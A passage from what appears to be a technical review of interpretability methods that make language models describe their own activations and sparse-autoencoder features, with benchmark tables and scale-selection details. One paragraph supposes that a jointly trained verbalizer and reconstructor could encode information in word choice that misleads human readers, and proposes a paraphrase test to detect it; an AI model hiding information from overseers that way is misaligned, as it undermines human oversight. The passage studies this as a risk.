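| a singer called Neil | (3, 0) | 1 | 90% |
| Neil Diamond | (3, −1) | 4 | 60% |

The wrong name does much worse than the vague description. If the verbalizer is unsure which of the two singers is meant, naming one scores better on average than the vague description only when the name has a better than 75 percent chance of being right. Scoring by reconstruction therefore discourages confident guesses. However, the right name recovers only 10 percentage points more than the vague description, so training only weakly rewards learning to tell the singers apart. Descriptions can get a high average reconstruction score even if they give the topic and leave out the exact unit.

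Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor jointly could also lead them to use words in ways that help rebuild the vector but mislead a human reader. One test is to paraphrase a description before passing it to the reconstructor. If the reconstruction is much worse, some of the information was in the choice of words rather than their meaning.

#### Changing the activation

A causal swap tests whether the model uses the concept a description names. Patchscopes and SelfIE produce only text, but Oracle Lens also provides a direction for each phrase. Researchers can therefore subtract one concept's direction and add another's, as in the swaps with Concept Lens vectors.

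Subtraction is the most useful test of whether a description comes from word associations. If "black hole" came only from the describing model's habits, removing its direction from the activation should have little effect. Adding a new concept can change the answer even if the original description was wrong, because it adds information of its own. As with Concept Lens vectors, subtraction isn't decisive, because the direction for "black hole" overlaps with those for related ideas.

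Swaps and reconstruction are complementary. Reconstruction covers everything in the activation, including information the model never uses, while a swap tests one concept at a time, and only for effects on the answer that the researchers chose to measure.

### Oracle Lens and Concept Lens on the same activation

Gong and colleagues compared Oracle Lens with their own method on the 2,400 unfinished texts from their main benchmark. The original oracle, which Anthropic trained for Claude Haiku 4.5, isn't public, so they used a public version for Qwen3.6-27B that reads a single layer. Each method received the same activation and could return ten outputs.

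| Method | Target appears in an output | An output is exactly the target |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 1.08% | 1.08% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 2.79% | 2.79% |
| Oracle Lens | 2.17% | 0.38% |

Oracle Lens writes descriptions, so the first column is the fairer measure for it. By that measure, Oracle Lens found the target in 52 texts, while Concept Lens found it in 26 with the J-lens and 67 with the R-lens. The R-lens version's lead of 15 texts could be chance. The inputs also weren't equal, because Concept Lens consults the original text when it proposes phrases, while Oracle Lens works from the activation.

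All three scores are extremely low. The public oracle reads layer 44, but in this model the first tokens of the target concepts become readable mainly around layers 50 to 60. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well either method works where the concept is easiest to read. It does show a drawback of being tied to one layer, since Oracle Lens would have to be retrained to read layer 55.

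The estimate of 2,000 to 4,000 GPU-hours for that training is extrapolated from running part of the public procedure. The files for the one layer take up 169 GiB, compared with 5 GiB for Concept Lens across 52 layers. A reading takes 5.1 seconds, slightly longer than Concept Lens takes for all 52 layers.

### Descriptions of sparse features

A feature's decoder vector has the same dimensions as an activation, so researchers can insert it into a prompt in the same way. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) did this with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2B, a small Google model. They asked the model for the meaning of the word "X" and replaced the activation at "X" with the decoder vector. This method requires no passages that activate the feature, so the description depends only on the model's weights, the wording of the prompt and the scale of the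 inserted vector.

#### Scale and layer

A decoder vector gives a direction but no natural length, so the researchers had to choose a scale for it. The model's explanations depended heavily on that scale. At low scales, they were contradictory, probably because the signal was too weak. At high scales, the model gave generic phrases such as a word "used to refer to something specific". The best scale also varied from feature to feature.

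They chose the scale automatically by combining two measurements. The first is the similarity between the decoder vector and the model's internal state just before it answers, which indicates whether the vector's signal has reached that point. The second is the entropy of the first word of the answer, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible words. Entropy often dipped at scales of 30 to 50, near the scale that gave the best explanation, and rose again as the answers became generic. The combination put the best scale among its top three choices much more often than either measurement did alone.

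They also tried subtracting the scores they got when an average word embedding replaced the feature in the prompt. This correction is nearly the same as BALOR, but it did not significantly improve the results. The model's associations are harder to estimate for a feature than for an activation, because a feature has no original word to put back into the prompt.

The vector's scale mattered more than the layer at which it was inserted into the prompt. Kharlapenko and colleagues used layer 2 and found that the embedding layer worked too. The layer the feature comes from affects the similarity scores, so each layer needs its own threshold for discarding bad explanations.

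#### Accuracy

The researchers took half the features in layer 6 and generated 32 explanations for each. A larger model judged that these agreed with the existing labels for about 51 percent of the features. The researchers then checked 100 of the disagreements by hand. When they accepted explanations that captured the general meaning, only the explanation from the inserted vector was right in 33 cases, and only the existing label was right in 9. When they were stricter, the figures were 20 and 21. The existing labels were a weak standard, because GPT-3.5 had written them from only a few passages.

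Later studies trained the describing step on features that already had labels. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to describe its own features. On 1,550 features left out of training, its descriptions scored 76.2 out of 100 for similarity to the existing labels. The untrained method scored 40.1 with the best of five scales. Copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 58.5, so the fine-tuned model had learned to do more than copy labels from similar features.

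Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, left the language model unchanged and trained only a small adapter that transforms the vector before insertion:

$$f(\mathbf{h}) = \alpha\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, this adapter has just 4,097 parameters, one for the scale $\alpha$ and 4,096 for the vector $\mathbf{b}$. To test a description, the researchers had a model write texts that matched it and counted how many activated the feature. The table gives this hit rate for the best adapter on each set of features. The best adapter for the Llama Scope features was trained on the Goodfire features, and the best one for the 70B model had an extra term with many times more parameters.

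| Features | Untrained insertion | Existing labels | Labels with paraphrases | Best adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 36.6% | 41.1% | 47.6% |
| Goodfire, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.4% | 50.8% | 56.1% | 59.2% |
| Goodfire, Llama-3.3-70B | 48.1% | 50.0% | 60.4% | 69.7% |

By this measure, the adapters thus produced better descriptions than the labels they had learned from. In one example the researchers picked, the existing label was about completing a code snippet, and only 2 percent of the texts matching it activated the feature. The untrained method produced descriptions about a small hill, an alarm and a formal meeting. The adapter's description was about event listeners and callback functions, and 100 percent of the texts matching it activated the feature.

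About 85 percent of the improvement in loss, measured on features left out of training, came from $\mathbf{b}$, which is the same for every feature. When the researchers inserted a zero vector, $\mathbf{b}$ alone led the model to write a generic description in the style of the training labels. The adapter therefore largely learns what a label usually looks like. This makes the answers more consistent, but it also gives the describing model new default patterns it can follow when the vector is unclear.

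#### Multi-token units

These scores are averages over features of every kind, so they don't show how often a free-text description recovers a multi-token unit. The individual examples suggest a problem with exact wording. One feature in Gemma 2B activates on words that begin with "Char". When asked for its meaning, the model wrote about gifts, as in "charity", or about something charming. A single-token list for such a feature could have contained "Char". The free-text description presented a fragment as if it were a whole word, which is the opposite of the mistake in the list of surname endings.

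Kharlapenko and colleagues got closer with a prompt that asked the model to repeat "X" exactly four times. Asking the model what a "Neil Young" feature means might produce "a Canadian singer", which is informative but doesn't show whether the feature responds to the name or to the topic. Asking it to repeat the feature might produce the name itself.

The hit rate can't settle this question either. If a feature activates on "Young" after any first name, every text about Neil Young will activate it, so the description "Neil Young" will score 100 percent despite being far too narrow. Detection scoring, which tests whether a description can be used to identify the texts that activate a feature, penalizes descriptions that are too narrow. On the Llama Scope features, the best adapter only matched the existing labels in detection scoring, at 0.722.

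The best evidence for longer names comes from activations. Pepper and colleagues recorded activations on requests to talk about the subjects of 49,637 Wikipedia articles and subtracted the average. With an adapter that used a full matrix in place of $\alpha$, the description was closest to the right article 93.7 percent of the time on articles left out of training, compared with 1.3 percent without training. Many article titles take several tokens, but the model didn't have to reproduce them, because a good paraphrase also counted as a success. The adapters trained on sparse features reached at most 8.7 percent on the same test.

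These studies worked with sparse autoencoders, and transcoder features would be harder to describe. An autoencoder's decoder vector approximates part of the activation the autoencoder reads, so one description can cover both the feature's input and its output. A transcoder's decoder vector represents what the feature adds after the MLP. If a feature activates on "Neil Young" and writes information about folk music, a perfect description of its decoder vector would mention folk music and omit the name. Inserting the encoder vector instead might recover the name, but that vector is a direction the feature reads, and the model may never produce a state that resembles it.
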